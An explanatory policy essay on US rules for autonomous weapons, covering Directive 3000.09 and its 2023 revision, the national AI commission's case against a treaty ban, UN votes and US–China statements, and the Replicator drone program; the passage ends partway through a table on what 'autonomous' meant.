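# US defense policy on autonomous weapons and military AI

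## The rule on human judgment, 2012 to 2023

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed it on 21 November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revised version on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) noted that the directive was the first policy on such weapons that any country had announced. The directive permits these weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The directive covers only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has taken part in armed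 drone operations.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed that the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons but have said that competitors might compel it to do so. China is the competitor that matters most in Pentagon planning, and the main question about the policy is whether competition with China is weakening human control over the use of force. The answer depends on how much control the directive originally required, which was less than many officers and reporters have assumed.

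### Why the Pentagon wrote it

The stated purpose of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". It defined an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The causes of failure it listed included coding errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys, tampering in the supply chain and human error.

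The worry about accidents came alongside pressure to use more autonomy. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged the department to use autonomy "more aggressively" in its missions, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out the week after Carter signed the directive. Many people nonetheless thought the directive was meant to slow the use of autonomy. *US killer robot policy*, a 2013 critique from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), complained that one account had reported a promise that a human would always decide when a robot kills, and that others had reported a ten-year moratorium, neither of which is in the directive.

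### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but a person monitors it and can stop it before it causes unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the warhead to the target.

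The 2012 text left an important term, "specific target group", undefined. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines it so that a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 version, wrote a line-by-line commentary on the new text, *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), in which he called this its most significant clarification.

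A weapon can be autonomous without any machine learning. Gregory Allen gave the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for a radar signal that matches its library of enemy radars, and dives on the source. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles, however autonomous they are.

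Neither version of the directive prohibits any type of weapon or uses the phrase "human in the loop," but senior officers have misdescribed the policy. Allen quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, as saying in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorize each engagement at some point in the decision cycle. This was a surprising error, because the directive expressly exempts many supervised defenses of that kind from senior review. Two months later, General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, described the policy in much the same way.

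Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, said in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it intentionally omits any mention of a human "in the loop." By his account, human judgment means an informed decision by an accountable person before force is used, and that person may be a commander who approves a mission hours before a weapon finds a target. The Congressional Research Service similarly reads the standard as concerning people's decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and says it does not require manual control of the weapon.

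### The senior review

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has to go through realistic testing and a legal review. The senior review comes on top of these, and only some weapons need it. The 2023 text exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, so long as they fire at equipment and not at people;
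- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval, unless an earlier approval already covers it. The first decision comes before formal development, and research, prototypes and experiments before that point do not need senior review. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment, and that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get operator input before continuing.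 The officials also check that the design and the plan for using it account for risks to anything that is not a target, that a realistic test plan exists, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The second decision comes before fielding, which means any operational use, even of a prototype. At this stage, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary. Plans are enough for the first decision, but by the second, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Operators need training, an interface they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A full legal review must be complete, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings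 or data that could cause failures.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any one of the reviewing officials requests it.

### What changed in 2023

| Point | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
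| Approval before fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
| Exempt supervised defenses | Local defense of crewed bases and platforms | Also networked defense from another location, and defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
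| Modified weapons | No explicit rule on renewed approval | New review if algorithms, missions, settings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
| Waiver | The three approving officials may request it; it cannot cover the legal review | Any one official may request it; no exception for the legal review |
| AI Ethical Principles | None existed | Weapons that use AI must follow them |
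| Flowchart and working group | Neither | Both |

Several of these changes are administrative. The Pentagon had split its acquisition office in two in 2018, so the new version had to divide the old under secretary's duties. A program manager can use the flowchart to check the exemptions one at a time. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff, advises the services on whether a weapon needs review and prepares the file for the officials who decide. Scharre recalled that under the 2012 text it was not clear where to take such questions. The new version also requires program offices to record why a weapon is exempt, both before development and again before fielding.

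In February 2020, the defense secretary adopted five AI Ethical Principles for all of the department's AI. "Responsible" means that personnel use appropriate judgment and stay answerable for what the AI does. "Equitable" means that they take deliberate steps against unintended bias, and "traceable" means that staff can understand and audit the methods and data. An AI capability is "reliable" if it has well-defined uses and has passed tests for them throughout its life. The fifth principle, "governable", bears most directly on weapons because it requires the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

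Horowitz told reporters on the day of release that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. The department had to reissue, update or cancel the directive after ten years anyway. Horowitz was right about the central standard and the two-stage review, and Human Rights Watch, a critic of the policy, agreed that its substance had survived. But the wider exemptions were more than a clarification. In 2012 a supervised weapon was exempt from review only if it was located at the crewed base or on the crewed platform it defended. Scharre explained that people nearby could then shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 exemptions no longer require people to be nearby. Breaking Defense noted that a weapon may therefore keep firing after its remote supervisor loses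 the connection, which could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack but kill people if the weapon has malfunctioned.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is even looser, because it drops the condition that the attack be sudden or massed. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the same outlet that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". On his reading, a supply robot in enemy territory could fight a tank formation it happened to encounter, as long as it did not target humans, though tanks usually have crews inside.

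A less noticed change was the deletion of the 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets when it loses communications. The rule's effect mostly survives, because a drone meant to pick targets once an enemy jams it has the kind of autonomous mode that triggers the senior review. Similarly, although the waiver may now cover the legal checks inside the senior review, a separate clause still requires the services to conduct a legal review of every such weapon they acquire or modify.

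Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to other wording as well, and some of its objections are stronger than others. It argued correctly that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure", and Scharre thought so too. The group also protested that the drafters had cut several references to "control", including a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. A Pentagon official replied that people kept asking how control differed from judgment. The new text still requires protection against outsiders who interfere with a weapon. The group's least convincing complaint is that "unintended engagement" now covers only attacks on the wrong target and leaves out other harm to civilians, since the 2023 definition keeps the words about unacceptable collateral damage.

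### Three weapons under the rules

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but when missiles arrive faster than a person can track them, the operator switches on an automatic mode and the gun engages them by itself. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon, and it counts as operator-supervised as long as the crew can stop it. It needs no senior review because it fires at equipment, in this case missiles, to defend a crewed ship under sudden attack. Horowitz sees human judgment in the commander's decision to authorize the gun and in the operator's decision to switch on the automatic mode. In 2015, the Navy would have needed senior approval to put such a gun on an uncrewed vessel. Since 2023, it has not needed that approval, provided that somebody supervises the gun.

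If a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous and exempt because the pilot chose the target. This is true even though nobody can call the missile back and its own seeker guides it in. For missiles that lock on only after launch, the classification depends partly on how crews use them. They are also semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, once active, will detect only the targets the operator selected.

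Horowitz describes a future version that searches with computer vision in a place without communications, and he regards it as today's missile with a smarter seeker. That is a fair way to show where the human decision lies, which is his purpose, but it is less helpful for classifying the missile. The missile is semi-autonomous if the pilot sends it after one particular flight of bombers, but autonomous under the definition of a specific target group if it is sent to find any bomber of a given type. No exemption obviously applies in the second case.

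The third weapon is a drone that searches an area and strikes any tank it finds, without human confirmation. Because "any tank" is a general class of target, the drone itself selects what to strike. It is an offensive weapon and no one supervises it, so the Army would have to take it through both stages of review. Officials would want to know how the drone stays within its area and time limit, what it does when it reaches either, and how it tells a tank from a tractor or a bus when the enemy is using decoys. Horowitz expects such questions to be easiest to answer on "cleaner" battlefields, as with ships or aircraft, and hardest on the ground. If the officials were satisfied, they could approve the drone to strike without confirmation. The human judgment would lie in the commander's decision to send it to that place at that time.

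### How much the word "appropriate" binds

The main criticism of the directive arises from cases like the drone. Human Rights Watch points out that neither version explains what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. It would prefer a requirement of "meaningful human control" and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which are also common demands in the campaign for a treaty.

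The vagueness is deliberate. A US government paper from August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" and says that no fixed level of judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon. Horowitz adds that the government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a degree of supervision that many ordinary guided weapons lack, as do unguided ones. A ship's gun that must stop a missile within seconds does seem to need a different rule from a drone searching for targets over a town, since a rule strict enough for the drone would prevent the gun from firing in time.

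This is a good argument against one fixed level of control, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not publish several, one for each kind of weapon or setting. The directive comes closest to that with its limits on time and area, which Scharre takes to mean that the department cannot field a weapon with no bounds on either. But the directive sets no figure for either limit. Both depend on what the commander and operator intend, so a weapon that searches a wide area for a long time can comply if the commander wants that. The restraint on such a commander is that three senior officials must agree, and the directive leaves much to their discretion.

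Like Horowitz, DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should stop evaluating AI by whether a human is in or on the loop. Horowitz wants officials to speak of judgment and responsibility, while DiNapoli argues for meaningful human control and asks how much control people keep over a whole process.

A second criticism is that the categories are hard to separate in practice. In July 2026, after the White House had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* applied the idea of a specific target group to a hard case. Aircraft spot a formation of tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A commander selected the formation, but once it has broken up, software determines which tanks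 in the area used to belong to it. The definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt those tanks down one by one, and the article expresses doubt that anyone could say whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

The Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, also blurs the line. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that a person still made the final decision on each target. The same machine can thus fall into different classes depending on its orders. The 2023 text partly addresses this by requiring review of any weapon with an autonomous mode, unless the exemptions for supervised defense or non-lethal force cover it, and by forbidding commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. However, the classification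 depends on how the Pentagon intends the weapon to function. If the software could select targets but the service says it will not allow this, the weapon may reach the troops as semi-autonomous, with only orders and training preventing its use as an autonomous one.

### How many weapons have gone through

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review, and no later count is public. The outlet noted that either no program had met the conditions for review or those that did had received waivers. Allen wrote in 2022 that no organization in the department had even attempted the review, and took this as proof of how demanding it was. The lack of attempts may equally reflect officers' belief, which Allen also documented, that the policy forbade such weapons. When campaigners asked again on 30 January 2023, an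 official said he could not comment on individual systems. Just Security found no report of US forces deploying an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no Pentagon statement denying it.

Congress has since added reporting requirements. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, the defense secretary must tell the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report to those committees, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. The act for 2026 requires notice to Congress of any waiver.

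## Opposition to a ban and the argument from China, 2021 to 2026

The United States already opposed a treaty ban on autonomous weapons when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) argued for that position at length in its final report in March 2021. Congress had created the commission through the 2019 defense authorization act to review advances in AI. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported that the chairman, Eric Schmidt, believed the United States was ahead but China was catching up. The vice chairman, Robert Work, warned that the US military could lose its technical advantage within a decade.

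### Who the commissioners were

Congressional committees nominated twelve of the fifteen commissioners, and the secretaries of defense and commerce nominated the other three, according to NSCAI's published list. Schmidt had run Google, and Work had been deputy secretary of defense. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, and Andy Jassy headed Amazon Web Services. Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Moore directed AI at Google's cloud business. Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist who had founded the CIA-backed fund In-Q-Tel, sat on technical advisory boards at Google and the arms maker Lockheed Martin, Inside Defense reported. Several others came from universities and research institutes.

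Asked about bias, Horvitz said that the commission had consulted civil society groups and academics, and that he had abstained from work on recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector. Abstaining deals with one conflict of interest, but not with the wider problem of technology executives advising the government to buy more technology. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued for access, and a judge ordered the commission to open its meetings and release its records.

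### The case against a ban

NSCAI's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argued that autonomous weapons can obey the law of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorizes their use. The law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian deaths that are excessive for the military gain. A human commander would still have to weigh civilian deaths against military gain, but the commission expected better target recognition to help distinguish fighters from civilians. It cited a study that blamed misidentified targets for about half of the incidents in Afghanistan in which US forces killed or injured civilians. According to the Congressional Research Service, a US government paper made a similar humanitarian case in 2018.

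The commissioners thought that once a person had authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could complete the remaining steps alone. They wanted more frequent human checks in a city than under water or in space. But they rejected a rule that a person must approve every step, because commanders might respond by using less precise, unguided weapons.

The commission also trusted the Pentagon's existing procedures to keep such weapons safe and lawful, which was its weakest judgment. It said Directive 3000.09 required senior approval of any lethal autonomous weapon, overlooking the exemptions, and it expressed confidence in a review that no weapon was then known to have gone through.

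The commissioners' objections to a treaty were more practical. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, but had not agreed on a definition. The commissioners thought a loose definition might outlaw weapons that the United States already used. They also thought that nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors would need access at short notice to a weapon's code, which few militaries would show to a rival. Counting drones like the Altius, whose classification depends on their orders, would not show how a country used them.

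The commission doubted that Russia and China would honor even a verifiable ban, writing that their commitments "likely would be empty ones". A treaty would then restrain mainly the United States and its allies. It might also divide them, because allied forces would find it harder to fight together if only some of their countries had joined. In March 2021, however, no country with a US mutual defense agreement supported a ban. As evidence about its rivals, the commission noted that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots to Syria and that neither Russia nor China had published an equivalent of the directive. Secrecy about procedures is weak evidence that none exist, and the commission wrote only that the two countries "likely" lacked them. It did not rule out limits on particular technologies once those limits could be verified.

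### What the commission proposed instead

The commission wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. AI could still help with tasks such as early warning. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review similarly promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

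For other weapons, the commission proposed talks with Russia and China about how AI could escalate a crisis. The talks might produce an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a conflict from escalating in certain situations without human intervention. The commission also recommended common testing standards with allies and research on records of a weapon's operation that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check. It recommended further research to develop locks against unauthorized use, which the United States might share with its rivals, as it had shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

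### The argument from competition

The commissioners did not set out their reasoning about China as a formal argument, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Weapons that choose targets without waiting for a person react faster and can keep fighting when an enemy jams communications, so they give their owner an advantage.
2. China will field such weapons whatever the United States does.
3. Nobody can verify a ban, so a treaty would restrain only countries that keep their word.
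4. Facing these weapons without having any is worse than a world in which both sides have them.

Opponents of a ban cited China in arguing that the United States should refuse one and build autonomous weapons. Similar thinking about China later shaped Replicator, a drone program that the Pentagon announced in 2023 to counter China's advantage in numbers.

In the table below, two countries each decide whether to hold back or to delegate, which here means letting weapons choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better. The table shows one country's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

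| One country's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Delegate, with reliable weapons and no treaty | 4 | 1 |
| Delegate, with unreliable weapons that cost their owner 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Delegate, under a treaty that costs a violator 2 if the rival complies | 2 | 1 |

If the weapons are reliable and there is no treaty, each country does better by delegating. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival delegates. Both countries therefore delegate and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this version the prediction about China is unnecessary, because delegating is the best choice even against a rival that holds back.

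Unreliable weapons reverse the result. If accidents and unintended attacks reduce the owner's payoff by 2, delegating yields 2 and holding back yields 3 when the rival holds back. When the rival delegates, the payoffs are −1 and 0, so each country does better to hold back whatever its rival does. Any reduction above 1 has the same effect. The argument therefore depends heavily on the weapons working. Testing that makes them more reliable also weakens a country's selfish reason for restraint.

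Under the treaty, if a country's rival holds back, the country gets 3 by holding back and 2 by delegating, so mutual restraint is stable. If the rival delegates, the country gets 1 by delegating and 0 by holding back, so mutual delegation is stable too. The outcome therefore depends on what each country expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back yields 3*p* on average and delegating yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better only when *p* is above one half.

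Verification doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose a violator suffers the penalty only if caught, which happens with probability *q*. The expected penalty is then 2*q*, which exceeds the gain of 1 from cheating when *q* is above one half. A larger penalty would deter cheating at a lower chance of detection.

The commission's reasoning about nuclear launch applies to a treaty on autonomous weapons better than the prisoner's dilemma it invoked. It conceded that nobody could verify a pledge of human control, but thought that countries would have less incentive to automate if they were confident that others were not doing so. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each country would automate whatever it believed about the others. And if confidence can discourage countries from automating nuclear launch without inspections, the lack of inspections is not by itself a sufficient argument against limits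 on other weapons. A defender of the commission could reply that autonomous drones are far more useful in battle than automated nuclear launch, and so more tempting to build in secret.

### What the critics say

Critics argue that predicting a Chinese buildup helps cause one. If the United States builds these weapons because it expects China to, Chinese planners have the same reason to build them, and each side can then cite the other's program as proof that it was right. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter in 2015 warning that an arms race would be all but inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* described the commission's 2021 report as encouraging a race with China. The commissioners themselves acknowledged that competition could push states to field untested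 systems and to favor fast designs that leave people less time for oversight.

This criticism is strongest where expectations matter, as they do under the treaty in the table. It is weaker without a treaty, because a country that changed only its expectations would still do better by delegating. The critics therefore want binding law as well as reassurance. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. Some supporters of limits also object on moral grounds, which calculations of advantage do not address. Egypt told a UN committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

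On verification, Human Rights Watch has pointed to the 1995 CCW protocol against blinding laser weapons. The protocol has no inspection system, yet the United States, Russia and China all joined it and no army has adopted such lasers as a standard weapon. Skeptics reply that blinding lasers were easy to give up because they offered little military value. They can also cite the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections either. The Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret program. The treaty against antipersonnel mines held in many countries for decades, but by late 2025 several of its members were reportedly planning to leave. These cases show that a weapons treaty can work without perfect verification, but they also suggest that governments keep such promises best when they do not think they need the weapon, and many now think they need autonomous drones.

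### China's statements and programs

Chinese officials have endorsed human control, though in terms that would restrict China little. At the CCW talks in April 2018, China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on their development. In its position paper, it described such weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in their attacks, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that picks its own targets falls outside that description if a person can switch it off. In a December 2021 paper, China said that weapon systems must remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time, but it did not set out a review like the one in Directive 3000.09.

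Less is known about what China has built. The commission's main example was the Blowfish A3, an armed drone whose Chinese manufacturer, Ziyan, advertised it as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. An advertisement is weak evidence of what a weapon does in combat, as the conflicting descriptions of the American Altius show. China's 2019 defense white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 featured uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. The parade showed heavy investment in robotic weapons, but not whether people or software select the targets. The premise that China will delegate targeting to machines regardless of US policy is a forecast that the public record neither confirms nor refutes.

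### From a voluntary declaration to votes against

The Biden administration preferred voluntary rules to a treaty. The State Department published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. Endorsing states pledge to conduct legal reviews, test military AI throughout its life and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but the declaration is not legally binding. China and Russia have not endorsed it. An earlier version, from February 2023, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text omitted this.

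In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission had wanted a similar commitment, and in 2021 it had described Chinese participants in unofficial talks as hesitant to make one. The statement covers only nuclear weapons and provides for no inspections. It also leaves open how far AI may shape the advice leaders receive before they decide.

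US positions at the UN General Assembly changed more sharply. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the votes on them show which states support moving toward a treaty.

| Date | Subject of the resolution | For, against, abstaining | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | Autonomous weapons: a report by the secretary-general | 152, 4, 11 | For |
| 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons: informal consultations in 2025 | 166, 3, 15 | For |
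| 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons: finish draft elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations | 164, 6, 7 | Against |
| 1 December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167, 5, 5 | Against |
| 1 December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118, 9, 44 | Against |

The early votes in favor make the US record look more supportive than it was. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), the 2024 resolution contained no mandate to negotiate a treaty because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one. In 2025, under President Trump, the United States voted against the autonomous weapons resolution alongside Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The abstention doesn't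 commit China to anything, but the United States, which often cites China to justify opposing the text, took the more hostile position.

The United States had also supported a resolution on military AI in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation as opposing the next one because it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. That objection applies to international regulation of any kind, even if China were certain to comply. The US vote against the resolution on nuclear command is harder to interpret, because the resolution demanded human control and oversight of those systems, which the United States had already promised. France and Britain also voted against it, and the votes do not show that any of the three countries wants to automate nuclear launch.

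### Geneva and Shenzhen in 2026

The commission's complaint about definitions became much weaker in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW works by consensus, so the United States could have blocked the text. Many states were willing to go further. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by a group that monitors the talks, listed 130 states in favor of a binding agreement in general. It listed 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, as ready to negotiate from the draft before governments when their final session opened on 31 August.

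Before the parties met in Geneva that November, seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations, which required consensus rather than a majority. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be binding. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia for the obstruction.

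In the same week, President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him saying that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes a narrower agreement, covering "major" military decisions, and notes that neither government had explained how it would work.

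No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, as Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but that phrase is about AI in general. Bessent's version goes beyond the 2024 statement by covering more than nuclear weapons, but it might still require no change in US policy. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in a particular valley is involved in the decision to attack them, even if the drone chooses which tanks to hit.

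## From Replicator to a command for autonomous warfare, 2023 to 2026

On 28 August 2023, seven months after approving the revised directive, Kathleen Hicks announced a drone program called Replicator. She said the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in domains such as the air, the sea and space. Attritable systems are uncrewed craft cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them in combat. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she wanted to overcome China's advantage in mass, which she described as "more ships, more missiles, more forces".

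A force of many cheap drones is harder to destroy than a few large ships and aircraft, which give an enemy only a few valuable targets. Shooting down a drone may also take an interceptor missile that costs more than the drone. The Pentagon's model was Ukraine, which by some estimates was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month against Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Replicator's two-year goal was therefore comparable to the number Ukraine could use in a month, although drones for the Pacific generally need a much longer range.

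### Money, systems and deliveries

The military services nominated systems they were already developing for Replicator, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, coordinated the work. Hicks did not set up a new acquisition program or ask for new money in fiscal year 2024. According to the unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), the team first asked Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead US forces in a war with China, what it needed. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023.

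*Move Fast and Scale*, a 2026 history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, puts Replicator's cost at about $1 billion over two years. The Pentagon asked Congress to let it shift $300 million of 2023 money, received more than $200 million in the 2024 appropriations act, and requested $500 million for 2025. The first two sums overlap because Senate appropriators canceled funds that the Pentagon had offered to shift and put the money into the 2024 act.

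The Pentagon named only a few of the systems, saying it wanted to keep details from adversaries. It confirmed the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that circles until it dives on a target and explodes, and three other aerial drones: Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X, and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. It reportedly also chose Anduril's Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle. Seven companies won work on software for autonomy and command. By November 2024, more than 30 companies had received contracts.

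In September 2024, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin started a second phase, Replicator 2, to defend important bases and concentrations of troops against small drones. In August 2025, his successor, Pete Hegseth, moved the program's resources to a new counter-drone organization, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

The first phase missed its deadline. By August 2025 the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems, according to a former defense official cited by the Congressional Research Service. The exact number is classified, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, Maher (2025) reports that T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase until that summer, also spoke of hundreds delivered. Allen said thousands more were on contract and considered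 the mission accomplished. That judgment is too generous, because the goal was to field thousands of systems, and those on contract had not yet been delivered. But his account does suggest that the program was late rather than abandoned.

The Pentagon has not published an explanation. Hicks and Sherman say that Replicator was on track when they left in January 2025 and that they do not know what happened afterward, but their history contains two likely causes. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, which largely froze spending at existing levels and on existing items. The United States also had a weak small-drone industry, because the Chinese company DJI had nearly cornered the commercial market and the supply of many parts. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned a House hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system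 could not meet a schedule like Replicator's except in very limited circumstances.

### What "autonomous" meant

Hicks applied the word "autonomous" to systems ranging from sensor pods at sea to supply vehicles, so readers can't tell much from the label about who decides to use force. Four functions matter here, and engineers can automate any one of them without the others.

| Function | What the software does | What was public about Replicator's systems |
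|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Steers the craft and keeps it on its route | Hicks's examples included self-piloting ships |
| Coordination of a swarm | Lets craft share information and divide up tasks | The Pentagon bought software for this in the second group of systems |
| Target recognition | Identifies objects such as tanks in sensor data | Officials did not confirm it for any named system |
| Decision to strike | Selects a target and attacks without an operator's choice | Officials did not confirm it for any named system |

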